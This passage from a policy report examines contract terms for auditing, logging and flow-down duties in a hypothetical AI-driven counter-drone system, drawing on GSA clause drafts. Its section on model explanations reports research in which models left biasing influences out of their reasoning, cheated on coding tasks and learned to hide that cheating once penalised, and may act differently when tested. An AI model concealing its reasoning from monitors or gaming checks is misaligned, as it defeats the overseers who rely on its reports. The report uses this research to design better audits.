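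| Incident | Why did an interceptor launch at a helicopter? | Mainly cyber incidents (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Mainly cyber incidents (DEFCON 658) |

The rights to audit costs are the most developed, because governments wrote them for contracts that reimburse a company's spending. An auditor using them could find out what the integrator paid to have the recognition model retrained, but not whether the retraining worked. The incident clauses cover intrusions into computer networks, so they would not apply if a system that nobody had hacked launched at a helicopter.

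The government loses many of these rights when it buys commercial products. It generally can't demand certified cost data for them, so the main cost clause doesn't apply. Inspectors may test what the supplier offers for acceptance, but they lose the right to inspect it during manufacture. The cyber incident clause isn't required in contracts solely for off-the-shelf items. The head of Congress's audit office can still examine records directly related to a larger commercial contract. However, the clause granting that right (paragraph (d) of FAR 52.212-5 before the recent rewrite) did not require contractors to create records they wouldn't otherwise keep. If the recognition software firm normally deletes its model's outputs after a day, auditors can examine only one day of outputs.

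In an other transaction agreement, the same office normally has access to records for prototypes above $5 million, and the parties negotiate the rest. British buyers can lose these rights by leaving a standard defence condition (DEFCON) out of the contract.

GSA's final AI clause restores some technical audit rights for commercial purchases. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the government may run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Will adds that contractors must supply certain documents and testing methods on request. The June draft would also have required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours. The final text limits this duty to material violations, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

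Anyone copying American clause numbers should check them first. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* has required Pentagon contracting officers to use a rewritten FAR Part 39 on information technology since 1 February 2026. The department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires them to use new text on information security and supply chains, along with a revised Part 240 of the defence supplement. In August a contractors' group still cited clause 252.204-7012 for cyber incidents, but the FAR Council's formal rules could move clauses again. As with Directive 3000.09, the safest course is to attach the dated text.

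### What the log should record

Suppose an interceptor launches at a helicopter. The software may have mislabelled the helicopter, the screen may have hidden its transponder reply, or the operator may have pressed the override too late. Investigators can tell which happened only if the log covers the whole sequence of events.

| Record | What the drone system logs | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
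| Inputs | Radar data, camera frames, transponder replies and weather readings, as the software received them | Whether the sensors could have revealed a helicopter |
| Version | A fingerprint of the model, its settings and the surrounding software | Whether the accepted version was running |
| Output and confidence | Every label and score for the track, including labels that later changed | When the mistake began |
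| What the operator saw | A recording of the screen and alarms | Whether the transponder reply was visible |
| What the operator did | Every approval, override and change of mode, and who made it | Whether anyone tried to stop the launch |
| Times | Times from synchronised clocks, accurate to 0.05 seconds | Whether the override came before the launch |
| Later changes | Corrections as new entries, each with a name and a reason | Whether anyone revised the record afterwards |

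The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The air force can therefore confirm that the model in service is the one it accepted, without the developer revealing the weights.

Recording the screen itself takes more storage than saving the data sent to it, but the recording shows what the operator saw. If the screen froze, a picture redrawn from the data would show what the operator should have seen. The console and launcher clocks also need to agree closely, because the override has half a second to block a launch. If the clocks differ by a second, investigators can't tell a late command from a failed one.

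An hour without log entries could mean that nothing happened or that the recorder had stopped. The system should therefore write a numbered entry every second and sound an alarm if the numbering breaks. A full disk should trigger the same alarm but must never block a launch or an override.

### How much to store

A video feed at 8 megabits a second produces 86.4 GB a day. Twenty feeds produce about 1.73 TB a day, and keeping them for 90 days takes about 156 TB. That would fit on eight 20 TB disks, which an air base can afford. Sending it all to the cloud would need a constant 160-megabit-a-second link, which is harder to guarantee.

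Longer periods are the real problem. American and British law generally allow six years for a claim under a contract, and DEFCON 609 requires contractors to keep records for about as long. Six years of video from all 20 cameras would take about 3,800 TB per base, so the contract needs to specify what the parties may discard. With 200 tracks a day, one possible schedule is:

| Record | Kept for | Storage per base |
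|---|---|---|
| All video from 20 cameras | 90 days | 156 TB |
| Screen recording from one console, at 2 megabits a second | 90 days | 2 TB |
| Two minutes of video of every track, from three cameras | 6 years | 158 TB |
| A random 1 per cent of all video | 6 years | 38 TB |
| Text entries | 6 years | 0.2 TB |

This comes to about 354 TB, less than a tenth of the space needed to keep everything. The random sample is needed because the software creates no track, and therefore no clip, for a drone it never detects. Without the sample, the older records would contain only objects the system had detected, and nobody could use them to estimate how many it missed.

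Compressed video may be unsuitable for replaying a fault, because the model may have received sharper images than the recorder saved. An uncompressed high-definition frame takes about 6 MB, so recording ten frames a second for 40 seconds takes about 2.5 GB per camera. That is too much to store for every track but reasonable for each launch, override and corrected label.

### Custody and tampering

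The air force should hold the complete log, because the integrator and the cloud company might be at fault in an accident. But the air force might be at fault too, for instance if it put one operator on a shift that needed four, so the base commander should not be able to edit the log either.

A hash chain makes edits to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering entry 500 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry. To guard against that, the system sends its latest hash every minute to the air force's safety office and to the integrator, so the forger would have to change those copies as well. At 32 bytes a minute, this takes about 46 kilobytes a day, and the hashes reveal nothing about the log's contents.

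The chain shows that someone has changed the log but can't restore the original, so the safety office also needs a second copy of the records. The chain also can't correct false data from a faulty sensor. During the acceptance test, testers should alter one entry, delete another and reset a clock, then check whether the safety office notices all three changes.

A clause for the drone system could read:

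> The system shall record every item in the schedule and sound an alarm within 10 seconds if recording stops. The buyer owns the log. After a launch, an override, a fail-safe response or a written request from either party, both parties shall preserve all records from one hour before the event to one hour after it, and keep them until the buyer's safety office and the supplier agree to release them. Nobody may alter an entry. The system shall log every person who reads the records.

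The supplier needs a say in the release because the records might show that it was not at fault. Two hours of video from all 20 cameras take up only 144 GB, so the air force can keep the video throughout a long dispute.

Read access should depend on people's jobs. Operators could review their own shifts, and safety investigators could see everything. The integrator's engineers would get the technical entries, plus clips of faults they have to correct. The base model's developer would normally get only error counts and the fingerprints of its own model.

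### Logs and incident records in the GSA drafts

In its drafts, GSA treated logs mainly as a way to protect government data. The March 2026 draft required "eyes off" handling, meaning a supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary. GSA wanted each instance of access justified, logged and visible to the government. It also wanted tools that would let the government keep detailed records of all processing.

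The June draft replaced this with five technical controls, described in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). One was an audit log that tracks processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log could show that the alert-writing model handled a request at 21:14, but not that it described a helicopter as a hostile quadcopter. This limit is sensible for a supplier's log, but a log without content would be useless as the only record of a weapon. The drone system needs a log without content for the supplier and a full log for the air force, with matching entry numbers.

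*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) called it unworkable to require contractors' staff to log every use of an AI tool. That would be true if staff had to write the entries by hand. A tool that records its own use avoids the problem, though a contractor can't add this function to someone else's product.

Both drafts also required contractors to preserve "all relevant logs, forensic images, and incident artifacts" for at least 90 days from a security incident involving government data. The rule has several weaknesses for a buyer of weapons:

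- The 90 days start with the incident. If the air force discovers an intrusion on day 100, the duty has already ended. The Pentagon's cyber incident clause counts from the contractor's report instead.
- The trigger is a security incident as defined in a federal information security law. A wrong launch caused by poor recognition would not normally qualify.
- The contractor has to preserve relevant logs that exist, but the rule doesn't require it to have made any.
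- Ninety days is short for an accident investigation, which may take a year or more.

Alston & Bird reports that some speakers at GSA's July listening session wanted incident reports to include behaviour that a model initiates itself. In the drone system, an example could be an alert-writing model sending a command nobody requested. The air force should list such events as triggers for preserving evidence, whether or not an intruder was involved.

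### Can an auditor rely on a model's explanation?

GSA's March draft required summaries of intermediate steps to appear in the output, the audit trail and, where applicable, the user interface. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept this requirement and the broader one on human oversight. The software around a model can record some of this information directly, such as which file the model retrieved and when. But the model's reason for choosing that file is generated text, which may not describe what produced the choice.

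Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They biased models towards particular answers, for example by giving them sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible justifications for their wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

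Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is not a full account either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and selected cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. At those rates, an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually miss the influence of a misleading note from an earlier shift.

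Stated reasoning can still be valuable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor reading a coding agent's reasoning caught 95 per cent of certain cheats, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The research group METR also found in 2025 that when a hint was too complex to use without working through it, models nearly always wrote that work out. These findings suggest that a model can follow a simple cue without mentioning it but has more difficulty hiding a long calculation. An admission in the reasoning is therefore a useful lead, but the absence of one proves little. Developers have since replaced all the models tested, and the percentages for a current model could be higher or lower.

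A summary of a model's reasoning leaves out further detail, and speakers at the listening session warned that summaries alone could create a false sense of security. They asked for the full reasoning, and the air force should too, although many developers show customers only a summary. The air force should not reward explanations that merely look good. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

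Investigators can get stronger evidence by rerunning the model with changed inputs. If they suspect that an operator's note, "attack expected tonight", led the alert-writing model to call a helicopter hostile, they could run the logged inputs 100 times with the note and 100 times without. If the model writes "hostile" 80 times with the note and 15 times without, the note affected the alert, whatever explanation the model produced. This test works only if the log contains the complete inputs, the settings and the exact model version.

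### Trade secrets

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that only a model's developer has the documents GSA wanted on how the model reaches decisions, so integrators can't supply them. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, argued that contractors can't audit how someone else trained an open-weight model.

Both objections are fair, but most audits don't need this information. The fingerprint identifies the version, and replaying tracks shows how it behaves. If investigators have to look inside the model, an independent expert could examine it on the developer's premises and give the air force answers to an agreed list of questions, such as whether the training data included helicopters at dusk. The developer wouldn't have to hand over its files. The contract should name the expert, or a way of choosing one,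 because the parties are unlikely to agree on anybody after an accident. The integrator can promise such an inspection only if its subcontracts allow it.

The same association objected that modern systems change many times a day, so reporting every change that could affect performance would be infeasible. With a log, the drone system would record every new fingerprint automatically, and the integrator would notify the air force in writing only of changes listed in the requalification schedule.

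### Records that the supplier may not see

The full log reveals the radar's range, the gaps in the defences and the times of attacks, so the air force will probably classify much of it. The engineers who could find a fault may then not be allowed to read the parts they need. The contract should require the integrator and the software firm each to keep at least two engineers with security clearances. They should apply for the clearances well before delivery, because approval can take months.

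Engineers without clearance can work from a reconstruction of the incident. If the system mislabelled a helicopter at dusk, the air force could film a similar helicopter flying at an ordinary airfield and send the firm the recording. Before sending it, the air force should check that the system makes the same mistake on the recording.

The air force might also want to penalise a supplier on the basis of a classified record. That would be unfair if nobody acting for the supplier could read it, so a reasonable rule would bar the air force from relying on any record it withholds from the supplier's cleared representative.

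Removing the content from a log doesn't always make it safe to share. For example, if a base's model normally handles 200 tracks a day and suddenly handles 600, a supplier could infer that the base was under attack. The air force might therefore release monthly totals, possibly after a delay, instead of hourly counts. GSA's final clause protects "government usage context", which covers records that reveal non-public activity when combined. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman proposed.

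### Detecting misuse without reading the data

A supplier may be expected to notice misuse or declining performance while keeping its staff away from government data. The final GSA clause keeps the seven-day deadline for reporting such changes. In its August comments, the contractors' group asked GSA to clarify whether people could review data for safety, abuse or quality. Speakers at the listening session asked for carefully defined exceptions for troubleshooting. According to Will, the final text lets security, support and maintenance providers see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Whether looking for misuse is "necessary" could still be disputed.

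Software can do much of this checking inside the air force's own network. For example, the specimen restriction on the drone system forbids supervision mode while crewed aircraft have permission to enter the airspace. A small program could compare the mode with the airspace status every second and count the overlaps, and the developer would receive only the count.

A ban on surveillance is harder to check, because a request to summarise messages may be lawful or forbidden depending on whose messages they are. A filter could flag suspicious requests for review by a cleared inspector from outside the unit using the system. The inspector would tell the supplier how many breaches occurred, without describing them. The supplier would have to trust the inspector, so it should have a say in the appointment. For urgent faults, a cleared engineer could get temporary access to the data itself, and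 the log would record the reason and every file opened.

### Too few auditors

These arrangements depend on people who understand both contracts and machine learning. But the Pentagon is losing contracting staff to retirements, buyouts and job cuts, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and other oversight requirements. The article argues that officials will have more power to waive checks but less capacity to judge when a waiver is safe. Writing an audit right into the contract won't solve that, because officials can choose not to use it.

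Sampling reduces the work of an audit. Twelve bases with 200 tracks a day produce 876,000 tracks a year. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 73,000 hours, a year's work for more than 40 full-time staff. Checking 300 tracks chosen at random would take 25 hours. As with the 300 override trials, finding no errors would be good evidence of an error rate below one in 100. Auditors should still review every launch and override, since a random sample could easily miss them.

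Software can check the hash chain, the fingerprints and the notice deadlines daily without a specialist. The scarce experts can then concentrate on faults that the software can't explain. They should examine records from ordinary shifts as well as from special tests. Participants at the listening session were concerned that a model might recognise a test and behave differently from usual, which is much less of a problem with records of real operations.

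To make sure audits happen, the contract could schedule two a year and set aside money for outside specialists who have no other business with the integrator.

### The White House accord's outside auditors

Some of the largest AI developers will also soon have outside auditors under voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

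| | Audit under the drone contract | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A duty that the air force can enforce | A voluntary commitment |
| Who appoints the auditor | The air force | The company |
| Standard | The contract's requirements and test schedule | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Suppliers covered | The integrator, and others if their subcontracts allow it | The six companies |

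The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to agree the scope of their work with the companies they are auditing. Companies normally pay their auditors in finance too, but financial auditors work to established standards and can face legal liability for poor work.

An accord auditor could still get more access to the base model than the air force has. If the drone system's developer is one of the six, its auditor might examine how the developer protects the weights and controls changes. But the auditor's report, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, wouldn't show whether the integrator's launch block works.

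The air force should ask the integrator to obtain the accord auditor's report, or at least a letter covering the points relevant to the drone system. The letter could confirm that the developer keeps a fingerprint of every version it releases, and that the auditor compared a sample of those fingerprints with the models customers received. The air force could then check one of the fingerprints against its own log.

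## Passing duties down to subcontractors and model developers

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The integrator can ask the base model's developer for a letter from the developer's auditor, but the developer has to provide one only if it has promised to. The integrator is held responsible if the cloud company deletes a recording too soon, so it has good reason to bind the cloud company by contract as well, but it still has to negotiate the terms.

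A flow-down clause works one contract at a time. The air force's contract requires the integrator to put a duty into its subcontract with the recognition software firm. The duty reaches the model developer only if that subcontract also requires the software firm to pass it on.

### Three ways to reach a supplier

| Design | In the drone system | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical terms at every tier | All four companies accept the same schedule of duties | Nobody can soften a duty on the way down | Many of the duties make no sense for some suppliers |
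| Prime contractor responsible for everyone below | The integrator promises the result and arranges its own subcontracts | The air force deals with one company | The integrator may promise things it can't obtain |
| Direct agreement with a critical supplier | The developer signs a short contract with the air force | The developer owes its duties to the air force itself | The developer has to be willing to sign |

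Identical terms suit duties that every supplier can perform in the same way, such as reporting an intrusion. But a cloud company with no connection to the launcher can't carry out a promise to block a launch within half a second. Copying the same deadline into every contract can also delay warnings. If the developer, the software firm and the integrator each have 72 hours to tell their own customer about a fault, the air force may not hear of it for nine days, or 90 aircraft passes at a base that has ten a day.

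Making the integrator responsible for all its suppliers avoids this drafting work, but the air force pays for the risk. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance each year that the developer withdraws its model, and a replacement would cost £6 million. A prudent integrator would add at least £240,000 a year to its price. If the integrator has only £3 million in assets, it couldn't cover the replacement, even though the air force had paid it to take on that risk.

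Direct agreements are common in the British construction industry, where a subcontractor that designs part of a building often signs a "collateral warranty" with the client. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed something similar for AI, with GSA negotiating government terms with the leading model companies and publishing a list of those that had accepted, so that each contractor would not have to negotiate the terms itself. This is one of the more useful ideas in the industry comments, because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software firm.

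The air force should keep any direct agreement with the developer short, because if it gives the developer technical instructions, the integrator can blame those instructions when the system fails. For the drone system, the agreement could require the developer to give 170 days' notice before retiring a version, provide a fingerprint of every version, and send urgent warnings about dangerous faults. The integrator would remain responsible for making the system work.

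### Where each duty stops in the drone system

| Company | Override | Logging | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Builds the console, launcher controls and radio links | Produces the complete log | Opens its records, premises and test systems |
| Software firm | Lets an operator's correction replace the model's label | Records every label, score and version | Opens its test results and its labelled images |
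| Cloud company | None | Keeps recordings for the agreed periods and logs who opens them | Refuses site inspections, but offers an outside auditor's report |
| Base-model developer | None | Supplies a fingerprint of each version | Refuses under its standard terms |

The override duty binds the software firm but not the cloud provider or the model developer. This does no harm, because the stop command travels by wire and radio without using the cloud or the model, so the air force needs no promise about it from those two companies. It is often easier to design a system so that a duty doesn't depend on a supplier than to persuade the supplier to accept that duty.

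The integrator has to pass the logging duties down to the cloud company, whose contract may end while the air force still needs the records. Suppose the integrator changes cloud companies in the third year, when the air force needs its clips for another three years. Under a standard clause on deleting customer data at the end of a contract, the old cloud company would delete them. The Association for Competitive Technology found a similar conflict in GSA's June draft, which did not specify whether the duty to delete government data or the duty to preserve evidence of a security incident took priority when a contract ended. The cloud subcontract therefore also needs the exit clause's rule against deleting anything before the air force has a working copy.

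The cloud company understandably refuses site inspections. If it had 10,000 customers and each wanted one visit a year, it would receive about 27 a day, and every visitor would be a security risk to the other customers. An outside auditor's report can show whether the company controls access to its buildings and servers, but probably not whether it kept a particular recording from the air base. The air force can check that itself by requesting 300 old clips chosen at random.

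Customers can also change standard terms by acting together. DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms, has since January 2025 required banks' contracts for critical technology services to include inspection and audit rights. It also lets banks pool their audits, so one team can inspect a cloud company for many of them. A cloud company can refuse audit rights to one air force more easily than it can refuse them to a whole industry that is legally required to obtain them. Several allied air forces could try a pooled audit without waiting for a law.

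The developer is harder to persuade. According to the Coalition, major model companies sell on non-negotiable terms that don't accommodate a customer's regulatory duties, and they don't sign compliance statements for individual contracts. The software firm can look for a developer that will negotiate, or reduce what it needs from this one. For example, if it runs a frozen copy of the model at the base, the developer can't change the model unnoticed.

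With an open-weight model, the software firm may have nobody to negotiate with, and the developer may not know the firm exists. The firm downloads the weights under a licence that typically offers them "as is" and disclaims responsibility for the consequences. So the firm has to take on the duties that a commercial developer might have accepted, such as testing each version, recording its fingerprint and watching for newly discovered weaknesses. But it can't take on duties that depend on the developer's private knowledge. If the air force must know exactly which images the model was trained on, and the developer hasn't published that information, the air force should exclude the model.

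### What the cybersecurity rules achieved

American defence contracts have passed cybersecurity duties down the supply chain for about a decade. Clause 252.204-7012 protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material such as engineering drawings. A contractor must include the clause in any subcontract that involves this information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. A contractor that stores the information with an outside cloud company must ensure the company meets a federal security standard.

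The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires subcontractors at every tier to report a cyber incident directly to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. The Pentagon's system assigns the report a number, and subcontractors have to pass only that number up the tiers to the prime contractor. The Pentagon gets the details without waiting for every company in between, and the subcontractor doesn't have to reveal them to a customer that may also be a competitor. A drone contract could use the same arrangement for reporting dangerous faults.

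Passing down the duty did not ensure that companies performed it. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the security controls the department required. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and made a company's security status a condition of winning the work. At first most companies could assess themselves. Phase 2, due in November 2026, would have required many of those handling sensitive information to obtain a certificate from an outside assessor.

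On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the move to Phase 2 of CMMC. The Department of War told contracting officers to amend open solicitations and remove the requirements from existing contracts. Self-assessments and clause 252.204-7012 remain. The department's procurement memo gives no reason for the suspension, but it cites an executive order as part of the basis for the department's wider overhaul. That order calls for removing procurement rules unless a statute requires them or they are essential to sound purchasing. Cost may also have played a part. The Association for Competitive Technology cites a Pentagon estimate that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on a third-party certificate at the second of CMMC's three levels.

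Whatever the reason, subcontractors still have the duty, but fewer of them will have to prove to an outsider that they meet it. An air force that passes down a logging duty should therefore also pass down the test for it. The software firm's subcontract should tie payment to its logs passing the alteration and deletion tests, as the integrator's contract does.

Congress has ordered similar rules for AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop an AI security framework and then amend its procurement rules so that contractors must comply. According to the National Law Review article, the framework must cover supply chain risks, unauthorised access, attacks that manipulate a model's inputs, and the poisoning of training data. It must add to CMMC rather than replace it. The framework was still unfinished in May 2026, and CMMC took more than five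 years to get from an act of Congress into contracts. A security framework also would not require the software firm to keep its model's outputs or help with an accident investigation, so the drone contract has to include those duties.

### The "service provider" in GSA's drafts

In its March 2026 draft, GSA tried to impose duties on model developers through the prime contractor. It defined a "Service Provider" as any company that was not a party to the contract but supplied, ran or licensed an AI system, even indirectly. The company did not have to be a subcontractor. GSA repeatedly wrote that "the Contractor and Service Provider must" take steps such as keeping government data separate or deleting it at the end.

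None of those paragraphs binds a company that has not signed the contract. The sentence with legal force was in paragraph (c), which made the contractor responsible for the service provider's adherence to the clause. GSA also wrote that its clause would override the service provider's commercial terms. It could do so between GSA and the contractor, but a contractor that had accepted the developer's standard licence would still have been bound by that licence. Complying with one contract could therefore have put the contractor in breach of the other.

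Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that, under the proposed clause, a contractor using another vendor's AI would have had to secure the government's rights from that vendor at any tier. The article also questions whether GSA could demand this in commercial purchases, since federal rules require a contracting officer to get a waiver before adding terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice. This requirement and the limits on copying federal clauses into commercial subcontracts leave the air force with few options. It can ask for a waiver, or get the integrator to negotiate the duty in ordinary commercial language.

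In June GSA dropped the single "service provider" and defined four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. If that draft had covered the drone system, the roles might have fallen as follows:

| Role in the June draft | What it does | Company in the drone system |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | Base-model developer |
| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | Cloud company |
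| LLM System Integrator | Selects and adapts the model for a particular use | Recognition software firm |
| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished product to the government | Integrator |

This improved on giving every company identical terms because each would have received only the paragraphs for its role. Crowell & Moring point out that the prime contractor would have had to work out which roles its vendors filled, and a company with several roles would have received several clauses.

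GSA also softened the contractor's responsibility. The contractor would have had to use "due diligence" in choosing and overseeing its suppliers, rather than answer for whatever a service provider did. It could have shown due diligence by passing down the terms or by obtaining an attestation, a signed statement from each supplier that it had implemented them. Letson and colleagues call attestation a practical alternative but warn that it depends heavily on third parties' statements being accurate. It is also weaker than a flow-down clause because it describes what a supplier has already done and may not commit the supplier to continue.

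The trade associations all wanted to shift the burden to others. The Coalition, whose members include many integrators, asked for a safe harbour to protect a contractor when a model company refused to cooperate. BSA (2026), a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to exclude open-weight developers that don't host a service, since the draft's definition covered anyone who trained or published a model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

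Each request is reasonable from that group's position, but if GSA had granted all of them, nobody would have been responsible for an open-weight model inside a contractor's product. The associations are right that a contractor can't bind a developer it has no contract with, but the contractor can still choose a different model, and a safe harbour would remove much of its reason to do so. A fairer rule would excuse the contractor only for refusals it disclosed before the government signed.

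GSA's final clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data, so it probably doesn't cover an open-weight developer that hosts nothing. That limit makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but it would be a poor one for a weapon. The drone system's base model runs at the air base, so its developer never sees the air force's data, yet a fault in the model's next version could send an interceptor towards a helicopter.

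### Claude inside Maven

Claude reached the Pentagon by more than one route. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer it to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic signed its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. Tillipman stresses that Claude's deployment in Palantir's Maven Smart System was separate from that agreement. She cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven during the Iran campaign.

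At least three sets of terms mattered: the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, its contract with Palantir for Maven, and the commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic. Anthropic says that its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses. Even a perfectly drafted ban on both in those contracts might not have covered an officer using Claude through Maven. Tillipman explains that a separate agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern such use, with different rights and remedies. Palantir and Anthropic have not published their agreement.

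Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement covered all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, which would include Palantir's. But Palantir couldn't give the Pentagon rights that Anthropic had not given Palantir. If its licence from Anthropic forbade a use that its government contract guaranteed, Palantir would have had to break one of the two agreements or replace the model.

The layers of contractors may also explain some of the mistrust. The Pentagon saw it as interference when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor how it was using Claude in an operation. But a developer whose model is built into another company's product will naturally ask that company, its customer, about use. A contract term specifying who may ask about use and which official answers might have prevented the argument.

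A direct agreement should therefore state whether it applies when the model reaches the armed force inside someone else's product, and which terms prevail if the agreements conflict. Section 3252 gives the government one power over companies it has no contract with. The Pentagon can direct a contractor to exclude a particular supplier from a national security system, including equipment integral to a weapon. It can use this power to remove a developer from the supply chain, but not to make the developer keep a log.

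### Finding out who is in the chain

The air force can't check the terms of a subcontract it doesn't know about. The software firm might switch to a cheaper base model without saying so, or the cloud company might move some of its processing abroad. GSA's June draft would have required contractors to disclose every language model "used or made available" in the work, along with every company filling one of the four roles. The Coalition objected that "made available" could cover every AI tool on a large company's computers. That objection is fair, and GSA could have met it by deleting "or made available".

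The deadline was a more serious weakness, because if a contract set no date, the contractor had 120 days after starting work. By then the integrator might have built the drone system around a model that the air force would have rejected. The integrator might also have broken Section 1532's ban on AI with ties to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The National Law Review article warns that contractors have to trace the ownership and funding behind each tool rather than rely on a familiar brand name.

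CSIS proposes that British suppliers disclose their upstream models, third-party components, and the countries where computing, hosting and inference (running the trained model) take place. They would do so at award and after any material change. For a weapon, the air force should ask for the list with the bid. A clause for the drone system could combine disclosure with flow-down:

> Before signature, the prime contractor shall list every company that supplies, hosts or can change the AI, the country where each does so, and every duty in the schedule that any of them has refused. The prime contractor shall put the other duties into its subcontracts and require each subcontractor to do the same. The prime contractor is responsible for any refusal it did not list. Any supplier that finds a fault that could cause death or injury shall tell the buyer directly within one hour.

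The list of refusals lets the air force decide how to handle each one while it still has a choice. It might accept a report from the cloud company's auditor, sign a direct agreement with the developer, or choose another bidder. The last sentence binds only suppliers whose subcontracts include it, so a developer's refusal of that duty deserves particular attention.

### The cost to small firms

The recognition software firm sits between a large customer and a large supplier. The Association for Competitive Technology says prime contractors could pressure its smaller members to accept terms that those members lack the economic power to get from a model company. Its typical member has fewer than ten developers, no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer.

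Suppose the firm earns $500,000 a year from the drone subcontract, with a 10 per cent profit of $50,000. A certificate that costs $105,000 over three years would take $35,000 a year, or 70 per cent of that profit. A newcomer could not spread the cost across several defence customers as an established supplier could. This burden on newcomers matters for product quality as well as fairness. CSIS notes that much of Britain's AI talent works in specialist firms and start-ups, while the ministry's ten largest suppliers receive 39 per cent of its procurement budget.

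The duties that matter most for the drone system are much cheaper than a certificate. Once the firm has written the software, recording each label and calculating a fingerprint cost very little. The association also asks for model flow-down wording that a small firm could adopt without an intensive legal review, and for an official to answer the firm's questions. An air force could provide both for less than it would lose if a good supplier dropped out. If it also wants a certificate, it should list it as a separate contract item and pay for it.

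### When countries' rules conflict

Export rules can block some duties even when every company has accepted them. Suppose the air force is British, the software firm is American, and the contract lets British auditors examine the firm's technical records at its office in Ohio. American rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even if the data never leaves the building. The National Law Review article notes that this can apply even to people who hold security clearances. The firm might therefore need a US government licence before it could honour the audit right.

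Since September 2024, an exemption for Britain and Australia has allowed approved organisations to make many defence transfers without a licence. The parties should check before signing whether it covers the records the auditors will need. The British directive JSP 936 requires projects to assess foreign export controls so that the ministry stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate its AI. That assessment should cover audits and accident investigations as well as deliveries.

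Secrecy rules can also prevent the integrator from passing a requirement down. If the air force classifies the distance at which the system must recognise a certain drone, the integrator can't put that number into a subcontract with a firm whose staff lack clearance. It could instead pass down a slightly stricter, unclassified requirement, or supply test images without explaining why it chose them.

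Governments can make conflicting demands for the same data. GSA's June draft favoured AI systems from which no foreign government could compel the disclosure of government data. If a British air force applied this test to an American cloud company, it would probably have to reject the company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order such a company to produce data it controls abroad, and a contract can't remove that power. The air force can encrypt its recordings and keep the keys, but then the cloud company can't run the heavier analysis on the recordings.

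Financial regulators spent years on a similar problem, which no contract between a company and its auditor could have solved. American law required inspections of the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but China restricted foreign access to audit working papers. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which Chinese companies could be removed from American stock exchanges if the restrictions continued. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American regulator announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

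A NATO agreement on quality assurance already gives allied armed forces a better starting point. It lets one member's government inspectors check a supplier in their own country for another member that is buying from it. American inspectors could therefore visit the software firm on the British air force's behalf without exporting anything. They would need the air force's test procedures and some training in machine learning, because most of their experience is with hardware.

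## Enforcing the clauses

If inspectors find that the drone system's override takes a full second instead of the required half second, the air force has proof of a breach. Its options then depend on the contract and on when the inspectors look. It can refuse the system and keep its money before acceptance, but after a wrong launch it can do little more than seek compensation.

### The buyer's remedies

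| Remedy | What the air force does | Use against a fault that shows only in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing acceptance | Rejects the delivery until the override passes its test | Strong, because it acts before anyone relies on the system |
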